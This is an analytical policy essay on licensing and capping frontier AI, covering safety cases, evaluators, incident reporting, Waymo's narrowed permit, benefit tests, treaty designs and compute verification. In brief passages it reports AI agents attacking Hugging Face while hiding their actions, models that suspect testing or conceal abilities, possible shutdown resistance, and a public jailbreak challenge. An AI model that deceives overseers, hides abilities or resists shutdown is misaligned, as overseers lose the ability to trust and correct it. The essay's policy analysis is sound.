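- The company detects people who keep trying and closes their accounts.
- Nobody can steal the weights.
- Later updates will not weaken these protections.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of a contest to break the filters. The conclusion is also less certain than any single claim. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. To be 99% confident that all four are true, the reviewer would have to be about 99.75% confident in each.

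In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or, for systems too advanced for people to assess, that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The developer of the tumour-marking model needs only the argument from inability. Developers of the best general models can no longer use that argument for hacking, so they have to rely on controls or trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is difficult to demonstrate when models often suspect they are being tested.

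Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway and missed the danger. AI companies could easily make the same mistake, so outsiders need to check their arguments.

### Outside testing

Under Anthropic's framework, an outside evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer. It would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and get reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish its own review, including any disagreement with the company about the level of risk. But the framework does not make that review a condition of release, so the company could start selling a model before the review appeared.

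A developer that can choose its evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Choice weakens the test even if no evaluator is lenient, because the developer can try several and report only the most favourable result. If each evaluator has a 90% chance of catching a particular dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that can try three has a 27% chance of getting the model through (1 − 0.9³). Anthropic suggests that a government agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation, including abandoned ones, would also help.

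The larger difficulty is that evaluators lack agreed methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal blueprint, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature community of independent evaluators.

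An applicant with a frontier model could not meet aviation's standard of proof. Engineers who design airliners aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could show this by flying, since it would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe to be 95% confident. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates. To license any frontier model, a regulator would have to decide how much less proof to accept.

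Legislators have proposed different bodies to do this work. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill whose text Congress.wiki reproduces, would put the testing programme in the Department of Energy. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they had complied, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Over a year, the minimum fine would be less than 4% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, so some companies might choose to pay it and deploy anyway. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* instead defines "independent verification organizations", which would be private outside testers.

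### Approval, conditions and incident reports

A licence to deploy would normally cover a stated use. The American version of ControlAI's plan includes an application licence for companies that build products on a licensed model. These companies would declare their product's purposes and sectors, and the regulator would automatically approve a product that was substantially similar to one it had already licensed and no more capable. A shortcut like this is essential because thousands of companies build on each popular model. Under ControlAI's plan, applicants' fees would fund the regulator, as they partly fund the FDA, so that it could afford enough staff to decide promptly.

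Tests before release will miss some dangers, so licensing should also include a way to learn from failures. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, urged lawmakers to add a system for reporting adverse events, like those doctors use to report side effects.

What a developer must report depends on what counts as an incident. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report one. Loss of control would count if it caused death or bodily injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. Deceiving the developer would count only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The agents in that attack tried to hide what they were doing, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it, but a lawyer could argue the opposite. The Institute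 for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that similar incidents could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose. A licence could avoid the problem by requiring reports of near misses as well as harm.

### How California narrowed Waymo's permit

California has shown how a regulator can take back part of a permission. In September 2021 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles gave the driverless taxi company Waymo a deployment permit, which let it sell rides outside a testing programme (California DMV, 2021). In November 2025 the department extended the permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

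California's rules for autonomous vehicles, approved in April 2026, require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for deployment (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles at each stage. If a car has no serious crash in 50,000 miles, a regulator can be 95% confident only that its serious crash rate is below about one every 17,000 miles. That is far too weak to show that the car is as safe as a human driver, so what happens after approval matters a great deal.

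On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused its freeway rides, filed a recall that described more than a dozen such cases, and later resumed the rides. On 5 November three of its cars entered another construction closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation on freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson as saying the reason was "an imminent hazard to public safety".

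The DMV left the rest of Waymo's permit in place. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company still offers rides on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. To resume freeway rides, Waymo has to show that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

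Waymo objected that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Both points may be true, but a good average does not show that the company has fixed a particular fault, especially one that came back after an earlier repair. The DMV was also right not to wait until a construction worker was hurt.

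The department could be this precise because the permission had separable parts. An AI licence could have them too, if the regulator wrote them in from the start. After an incident, a general model might lose its access to the internet, or its permission to work for hours unattended, while people went on using it to answer questions. The regulator could restore each permission once the developer proved it had fixed the problem. It could not withdraw or restore permissions in this way for a model whose weights had been published.

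The regulator would need a faster remedy for emergencies. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require the most advanced developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The department proposed by Sanders and Casar would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. That remedy is uncertain, because a model can keep an ability that it no longer displays.

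### Can "human-life-enhancing" be a legal test?

Many supporters of a cap also want to keep the AI that improves people's lives. A legislator might try to write this into law by licensing only "human-life-enhancing" systems, so that applicants would have to prove a benefit as well as safety. Several existing regimes require something similar, in quite different ways.

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, which Mark and Scher treat as an administrative precedent, a commercial reactor must serve "a useful purpose proportionate to the quantities" of nuclear material it uses. In practice, generating electricity meets the usefulness test, and the regulator spends its time on safety. The developer of a general-purpose AI model could show usefulness just as easily, but proportionality would be harder to show. A developer who wanted to train with 10^26 FLOP might have to explain what the public would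 gain that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could not provide.

**Radiation.** The International Commission on Radiological Protection advises that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. Governments call this test "justification" and usually apply it to a whole class of practice. In 2010, for example, a British minister decided that two designs of nuclear reactor were justified. International standards treat radioactive toys and jewellery as unjustified. A regulator who applied this test to AI might ask whether general assistants as a class do more good than harm, weighing tutoring and medical advice against fraud and lost jobs. Finding that they do would not show whether any particular model was safe.

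**Medicines.** The FDA requires evidence from well-controlled trials that a drug works for a stated condition, and accepts worse side effects when the disease is more serious. This is the most demanding evidence of benefit in common use, but it applies only to the stated condition. A company could run a trial of its model as a mathematics tutor, but not of everything customers might ask. Amodei puts the typical path of a drug through American and European regulators at seven to eight years, by which time a language model would be long obsolete.

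The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer but let its members exempt essential uses. A use is essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no feasible alternative exists. Asthma inhalers kept an exemption for years until manufacturers had replaced the old propellants. A general model would fail this test for most of its uses, since people can write emails themselves or use a weaker model. It might pass for designing a drug against an untreatable disease, but only if no specialised system could design it.

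"Human-life-enhancing" is vaguer than any of these. It leaves open whose life must improve, and compared with what. An AI companion may comfort a widower and also keep him from seeing his friends. Software that helps a farm keep more chickens in less space makes food cheaper, but anyone who cares about the chickens may think it makes the world worse. Regulators in different countries would reach opposite conclusions about a model that gives advice on contraception or criticises the government.

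Critics can fairly object that an official who applied such a test would be choosing which lives and values count, and would have great power over what people may say and read with the help of AI. Companies would also lobby hard to have their own products declared beneficial. Defenders can point out that governments already make choices of this kind, for example when they decide which medicines are worth the side effects. But a drug regulator starts from a disease that nearly everyone wants to cure, while a regulator of general models would have no such agreed goal to start from.

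Applicants for an ordinary licence probably shouldn't have to prove that their model is beneficial, so that people can decide for themselves what is useful. Anthropic's framework takes a similar approach, since the agency could consider only the four listed risks and would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. A benefit test makes more sense for exceptions to a cap, where the default is a prohibition and few applicants would qualify. The ozone rule is the best example to follow for that test, because its criteria are fairly narrow and the exemption ends when a safer alternative appears.

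### Which mistakes to reduce

A regulator that considers only safety will still make mistakes, and it still needs a rough idea of what people lose when it refuses a safe system. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications, and 10 of the systems are dangerous. Its review catches 90% of the dangerous systems and clears 95% of the safe ones. It will license 1 dangerous system and refuse about 50 safe ones (5% of 990). Most of its refusals are mistakes, even though the review is quite accurate, because safe systems are far more common.

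The regulator could make the review more lenient or stricter:

| Review | Dangerous systems licensed | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 50%, clears 99% | 5 | 10 |
| As above: catches 90%, clears 95% | 1 | 50 |
| Strict: catches 99%, clears 80% | 0.1 | 198 |

The best review depends on *R*, the harm from licensing one dangerous system divided by the loss from refusing one safe one. The middle review keeps out 4 more dangerous systems than the lenient one but refuses 40 more safe ones, so it is better if *R* is above about 10. The strict review keeps out another 0.9 dangerous systems but refuses another 148 safe ones, so it is better than the middle one only if *R* is above about 165. For a low-stakes system such as Utah's acne-prescribing AI, the lenient review is probably right.

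The same arithmetic applies to the burden of proof. If the evidence about an applicant is inconclusive, the regulator knows only that 1% of applicants are dangerous. Licensing that applicant does more good than harm on average only if *R* is below 99. Amodei's rule, under which doubt favours the developer, therefore suits cases where *R* is below that threshold, and ControlAI's rule suits cases where it is above.

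If *R* is high enough, no licence is worth granting. Under the middle review, the regulator licenses about 940 safe systems and 1 dangerous one, so if *R* is above 940 it would do better to refuse all 1,000 applications, which amounts to a cap. Under the strict review, that threshold rises to about 7,900. Better tests therefore make licensing worthwhile at higher values of *R*.

These calculations assume that a refusal is final, but the developer of a safe system can add evidence and apply again, so a wrong refusal often only delays the system. A wrong approval is also less serious if the regulator can suspend the licence. Suspension doesn't help once the developer has published the weights, which is a good reason to demand more proof from developers who plan to publish.

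Nobody knows *R* for a frontier model, and plausible guesses vary widely. Suppose that refusing to license a safe model costs the public $1 billion. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, so if a dangerous model were certain to cause an equally costly pandemic, *R* would be over 10,000 and even the strict review would not be good enough. If the model had a 1% chance of causing one, *R* would be about 100, and the middle review would be the best of the three.

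## Could states agree on the line, check it and move it?

Governments would disagree about *R*, the ratio of the harm from licensing one dangerous system to the loss from refusing a safe one. A national regulator can settle on one figure, but under a treaty, a government that puts *R* at 10 has to share a rule with one that puts it at 10,000. The treaty therefore has to specify who decides about a disputed system and who can change the rule. Each side also needs a way to check the other, because neither can rely on the other's account of what its laboratories are doing.

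### Three designs

An international agency could license developers itself. In 1946, the United States proposed a similar system for nuclear technology. Under the plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous atomic activity and licensed the safe ones. Baruch warned that the line between dangerous and safe activities was not fixed, and wanted the authority to revise it as scientists made discoveries. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, objecting that the United States would keep its bombs while the authority was being set up and that no state could veto the punishment of violators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but does not issue licenses.

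In 2023, Altman and two colleagues proposed an authority for superintelligence that would have more power than the IAEA because it could restrict how companies deploy their systems. A board of member states would presumably set the line, and the authority's own staff would classify disputed models, so each model would get the same classification worldwide. But the staff would need to see weights and training methods worth billions of dollars, and governments would suspect some staff members of working for a rival.

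To avoid this problem, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would oversee developers, and the organisation would check whether each country's oversight met a common minimum. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries. Aviation works similarly. In 2021 American officials found that Mexico's aviation regulator fell short of international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico fixed the problems more than two years later.

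Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. States usually prefer to let others bear the cost of sanctions, but under this rule a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate.

The proposal is weakest when states disagree about a single model. If Washington licensed a system that Beijing thought belonged under the cap, China could only argue that American regulation as a whole was inadequate, and few countries would stop trading with the United States over one decision. The proposal suits ordinary safety standards better than a cap that a single developer could breach with disastrous results. It also leaves out military AI, where it predicts slower progress.

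Scher and colleagues would give the decisions to fewer governments. In their draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council, which can add members later. A technical body authorises training runs and keeps the list of approved methods, and either government can veto its decisions. Changing a limit normally requires both governments' consent, but in an emergency the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute limits, the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

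| Design | Who classifies a disputed system | Who may change the line |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that licenses developers | The agency's staff | Probably a board of member states |
| Body that certifies countries | The national regulator | Member states, once they broadly agree on a new minimum standard |
| Coalition led by the United States and China | The technical body, unless either government vetoes its decision | Both governments together, or the technical body's head for up to 30 days |

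The emergency power could deal with a sudden discovery, but it does little about steady progress. If the two governments can't agree on a new limit, the old one stays, and it allows more capable models every year as training methods improve. If they improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, a two-year deadlock would be about the same as raising the limit from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The veto therefore helps whichever government wants a looser cap. Negotiators could reverse this by making the limit fall on a schedule unless both governments agreed to hold it.

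Vetoes could also obstruct inspections. The Executive Council approves challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site, and its proactive decisions need consensus. If approving an inspection counts as one of these, China and the United States could each block visits to their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes against it within 12 hours. However, no state requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

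### What a rival can check

Large collections of chips are the easiest thing to check. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A satellite can photograph the building and its power lines, and detect the waste heat. Satellites won't find a group of sixteen chips, which draws about as much power as three home car chargers.

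Inspectors can check the chips in a declared data centre against the owner's declaration. Suppose the owner has declared a million chips and secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. If the inspectors look for 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. These checks cannot reveal chips that nobody declared, though. Barnett thinks tracking new production would be considerably easier than finding chips already sold, because smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to open military data centres. Even a government that was complying would then find it hard to prove it.

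Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips used to serve customers can work in small groups. Inspectors could often distinguish the two by metering network traffic, without reading anybody's code. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because much of it consists of running the model, as serving customers does. Scher's group would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and later add tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves. Inspectors would probably also need to see code to confirm the exact FLOP total or that a run used only approved methods.

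Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed instruments that could confirm that a container held weapons plutonium by showing only a green or red light, without revealing the warhead's design. The three never put the system into operation. A comparable device in a data centre might report only whether a training run had stayed below the limit. If rivals don't trust any such device, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. This is easy to check, but it would also prevent the chips from running existing models.

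The other candidate lines give a rival less to count:

| Line | What a rival could check without secrets | What would require access to secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Declared chips, large buildings, power use | The exact FLOP and methods of a particular run |
| Pretraining loss | Very little | The model, and perhaps its training code and data |
| Capability or kind of system | Models that anyone can buy or download | Unreleased models |
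| Use | Products on public sale | Military and internal use |
| Research | Publications and the whereabouts of well-known researchers | What staff and AI agents are working on |

A compute limit has many faults as a measure of danger, but it is the limit that governments hostile to each other could most plausibly police. They could handle most other restrictions through domestic licensing, and accept that each side would know less about how well the other enforced them.

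### The 20% line for uranium

States already police a line on a continuous scale in nuclear technology. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. The IAEA treats uranium at 20% or above as directly usable in weapons, and aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth within a month, compared with a year for uranium below 20%. The metal doesn't change suddenly at that line, and a bomb would be impractically large at either 19% or 21%.

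By that point, however, most of the effort is over. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work, *W*:

W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Here P, T and F are the masses of the product, the waste and the natural uranium that goes in, and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. If the waste contains 0.3%, one kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units of work. Most of those go into getting it to 20%:

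| Enrichment | Share of the work towards 90% already done |
|---|---|
| 5% | 71% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |

So 20% would be a poor cap on its own. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67% and also limited the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile. Negotiators wanted warning of any attempt to build a bomb, so they chose limits meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough uranium for one. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%.

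Negotiators of an AI treaty could reason the same way, but they would have much less time. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. The draft agreement lets monitored data centres continue to run existing models, so a government that expelled the inspectors could exceed the prohibited level a hundredfold in under a month. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. If states dismantled the chips and the supply chain behind them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters decided against dismantling them so that people could keep using the AI they have.

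Training compute does have one advantage over uranium enrichment as the basis for a limit. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP has used only 1% of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP model, so a developer who stops at a 10^24 limit still has nearly all the work left to reach 10^26. Post-training is more like enrichment, because if a modification takes 1% as much compute as pretraining did, about 99% of the work is already done once the pretrained model exists. This is a good reason to set the cap on pretraining well below the level that worries people.

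The comparison fails in two other ways. First, the separative work in a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% will be the same in 2050 as in 1950, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Second, when Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, it no longer had that material, but a government that hands over a model's weights may have kept a copy.

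### Amodei's ladder

In January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing AI down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). By September he was proposing global coordination as the third step of a plan, after embedded evaluators and cooperation among democracies. He ranked possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow, plainly dangerous uses; testing before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and full pacing or a pause.

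Governments give up little when they ban a narrow use of AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can inspect the other's command system, but the promise is believable because neither much wants to let a computer make that decision.

Testing before release is harder because governments have to agree on the tests and on what counts as failing. It could also delay products that companies want to sell. At first, American evaluators could check more than Chinese evaluators could. Leading Chinese developers often publish their weights, so American evaluators can download a model and repeat the tests, which Chinese evaluators can't do with Claude or GPT. Neither side would learn anything about models the other never releases.

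A speed limit on self-improvement applies to exactly those models. Each government would be giving up a source of rapid progress while relying on a rival's statement about how much of the research its AI systems do. Companies can't yet measure that share reliably. A cheater might gain a great deal before anyone outside the lab saw signs of it. Amodei's embedded evaluators could catch cheating within one country, but probably not in a rival's laboratories.

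Full pacing or a pause covers the whole frontier and could freeze the competitors' ranking. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib also argues that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

A pause is the hardest option to agree on, but it might be easier to check than the speed limit, the next strictest option. Inspectors can see that a large data centre has no power or is running only existing models, but they can't tell from a chip count whether people or AI agents chose the last thousand experiments. Two governments frightened enough to accept a pause might therefore skip the speed limit.

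How much they need each other depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Suppose the United States leads China by *L* months and slows to a fraction *r* of its normal speed while China carries on as before. China catches up after *L* ÷ (1 − *r*) months. In that time the United States has made *rL* ÷ (1 − *r*) months of normal progress, so it has gained:

L ÷ (1 − r) − rL ÷ (1 − r) = L

By slowing down, the United States can gain only as much time as its lead, whatever speed it chooses. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the lead at around 7 months. At half speed, the United States would stay ahead for 14 months and make 7 months of progress in that time. The 7 months gained would be less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped to use for safety work.

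The United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down if China slowed down too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that China would slow somewhat, because the American models its companies draw on would be less capable. Export controls on chips might also widen the lead. In Amodei's November essay, the United States would pursue coordination with China while keeping those controls. The controls give the United States something to bargain with, but they also keep China in second place, a position Salib expects it to refuse.

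In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. A domestic slowdown with a somewhat larger lead might be enough if Amodei is right that it need last only a year or two, but if Lifland is right, it would only buy time to negotiate.

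### How governments could lose the option

Governments that wait for better relations may find that a cap no longer works. Barnett lists 15 ways in which they could lose the ability to restrain AI, and grades how hard each would be to undo. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- continued algorithmic progress
- a new method of building AI that needs far less compute, or large gains from compute at the time of use
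- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI models that act autonomously.

Another six would be hard to reverse, including the spread of chips to places nobody monitors and society's growing dependence on AI. The remaining four are reversible, and three of these are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and weak enforcement. Unlike researchers' knowledge of a better algorithm, a policy on inspections can be reversed when a new president takes office.

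Nobody can predict when the point of no return will come, so Barnett recommends that governments protect the option early, while it is cheap. This argument is convincing for some measures even to someone who doubts that a cap will ever be needed. A register of large chip clusters, for example, costs little and would also help governments fight smuggling and collect tax.

Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" makes the full recommendation much more demanding. It includes models that could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, and models that somebody could modify to do so. To be sure of preserving the option, governments would have to stop developers from training any of these models. That ban would be most of the cap, so a government that wants to preserve the option without deciding yet can adopt only part of his recommendation.

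### How a limit would end

Governments will be slow to sign a limit if they don't know how it ends. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set a duration and rules for withdrawal. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, for example, ran for 15 years, could be extended for 5, and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

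Finke compares several ways of deciding when to relax a compute limit. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. An absence of accidents is weak evidence of safety, because it would only reflect models below the limit. Someone who wanted the limit to stay could also cause an accident on purpose.

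Progress in safety research is the most accurate guide, and Scher and colleagues rely on it. Their conditions might include years of success in solving alignment problems and an expert consensus on the methods. These conditions are sensible but hard to turn into a test. In one experiment that Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten test questions, and nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. States that had treated the first result as proof of safety would have raised a treaty's limit too soon.

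Finke would therefore let states start before they agree on the conditions. During the agreement's five-year term, a new organisation would work out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, which the parties would have to approve. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Any party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The other parties should have time to respond if a state outside the agreement starts building one.

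This arrangement is probably easier to sign than the draft agreement, which would last as long as AI development remained catastrophically dangerous, perhaps for decades. But a government that wanted to race could refuse every proposed condition and the extension, then wait for the limit to expire. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could approve the next phase instead, so that one state couldn't hold up the conditions. That state could still leave by giving four months' notice and, with chips already installed, finish a 10^26 FLOP run about three weeks after the notice ran out.

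### Where governments stood in late 2026

American policy shifted during the year. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, with few rules and little transparency. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. This was close to licensing in practice, but developers had no published criteria to meet. By the end of September, the White House had announced its voluntary accord with six companies. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

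The White House's approach to China was also mixed. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to discuss pacing at their AI talks in September. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies also asked Washington to support international work on tools for pacing, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline is below the lowest step on Amodei's ladder, because countries would use it to report accidents to each other and it wouldn't forbid anything.

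China already has something like a licence for release. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to file them with the authorities and pass a security assessment, much of which concerns political content. In July 2025, China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to promote cooperation and shared access to AI. The proposal included no limit on how capable AI may become. Chinese views of the pacing debate are harder to judge from outside. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described Anthropic as having called for a global pause, and judged that the response had disappointed the company. Amodei now rejects a pause, so negotiators could not assume that the two sides understood even the proposal under discussion in the same way.

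The European Union has binding rules for the most capable models and a procedure for changing the threshold, but no cap. In 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which protects human rights and democracy. The convention sets no limit on capability and leaves out national defence. The EU's strongest influence may come from industry, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Any scheme to track new chips would therefore need European help.

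The 22 leaders who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September have less leverage over chips, but their request is the closest any group of governments has come to agreeing on a line. An institution that convened states whenever AI crossed a capability threshold would first have to define the threshold and decide which models had reached it. Without American or Chinese participation, it would have to do that mostly from published models and whatever companies chose to disclose.

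## Who rejects the division, and on what grounds?

An institution like the one those 22 leaders want would spend much of its time sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are. Several groups of critics think governments shouldn't build policy around that task. Some find a cap too drastic, while others think any route to a licence is too lenient.

### Defences instead of limits

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept part of the case for a cap. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. A cap would therefore slow capability growth, which matters less. They are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics share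 the chief executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want protection that works no matter who has the model. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. It could include repairing old software faster, keeping offline copies of hospital records and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

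Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, whereas an email filter can check the sender and the links. They also warn that restricting who may build models would leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could expose them all.

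The three researchers have some evidence that runaway progress isn't imminent. In tests this year, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced when they tried to do open-ended research. This fits with Anthropic's finding that agents did very well on a research problem that people had chosen for them and that had a clear score. Models are improving fast, so the result may not hold for long, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly.

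The best reply uses their own thesis that organisations change slowly. If so, organisations also defend themselves slowly, while attackers don't have to wait for procurement approval. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

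Suppose public models match a new hacking ability seven months after the leading company develops it, and a hospital needs twelve months to replace its vulnerable software. Anyone could then attack the hospital for five months. If a limit halved the speed of the developers behind the leader, they would need fourteen months to match the ability, and the hospital would finish in time.

Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and give the resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Resilience deserves more money under almost any view of AI, but it can't replace a limit if dangerous systems are close. It also works better against misuse than against loss of control, because a system that pursues its own aims might look for ways around each new defence.

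### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would decide which developers to regulate instead of which systems. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

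They compare AI to banking. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve each drug. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. They think an AI company is more like a bank, because much of the danger doesn't come from any single model:

- A rival state might steal an algorithm that the company guarded badly.
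- An employee might sabotage the systems that the company uses for safety.
- A capable agent that knows no dangerous biology might work with a weaker model that does. Neither would be very dangerous alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also avoids some awkward questions of definition. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine models, so a rule for each "new model" has to specify how much change makes a model new. A compute rule has to specify whether to count failed runs, or compute used to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered company report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or selling, and report major decisions in between. The unreleased model that does AI research inside its own company would be covered from the start.

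A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

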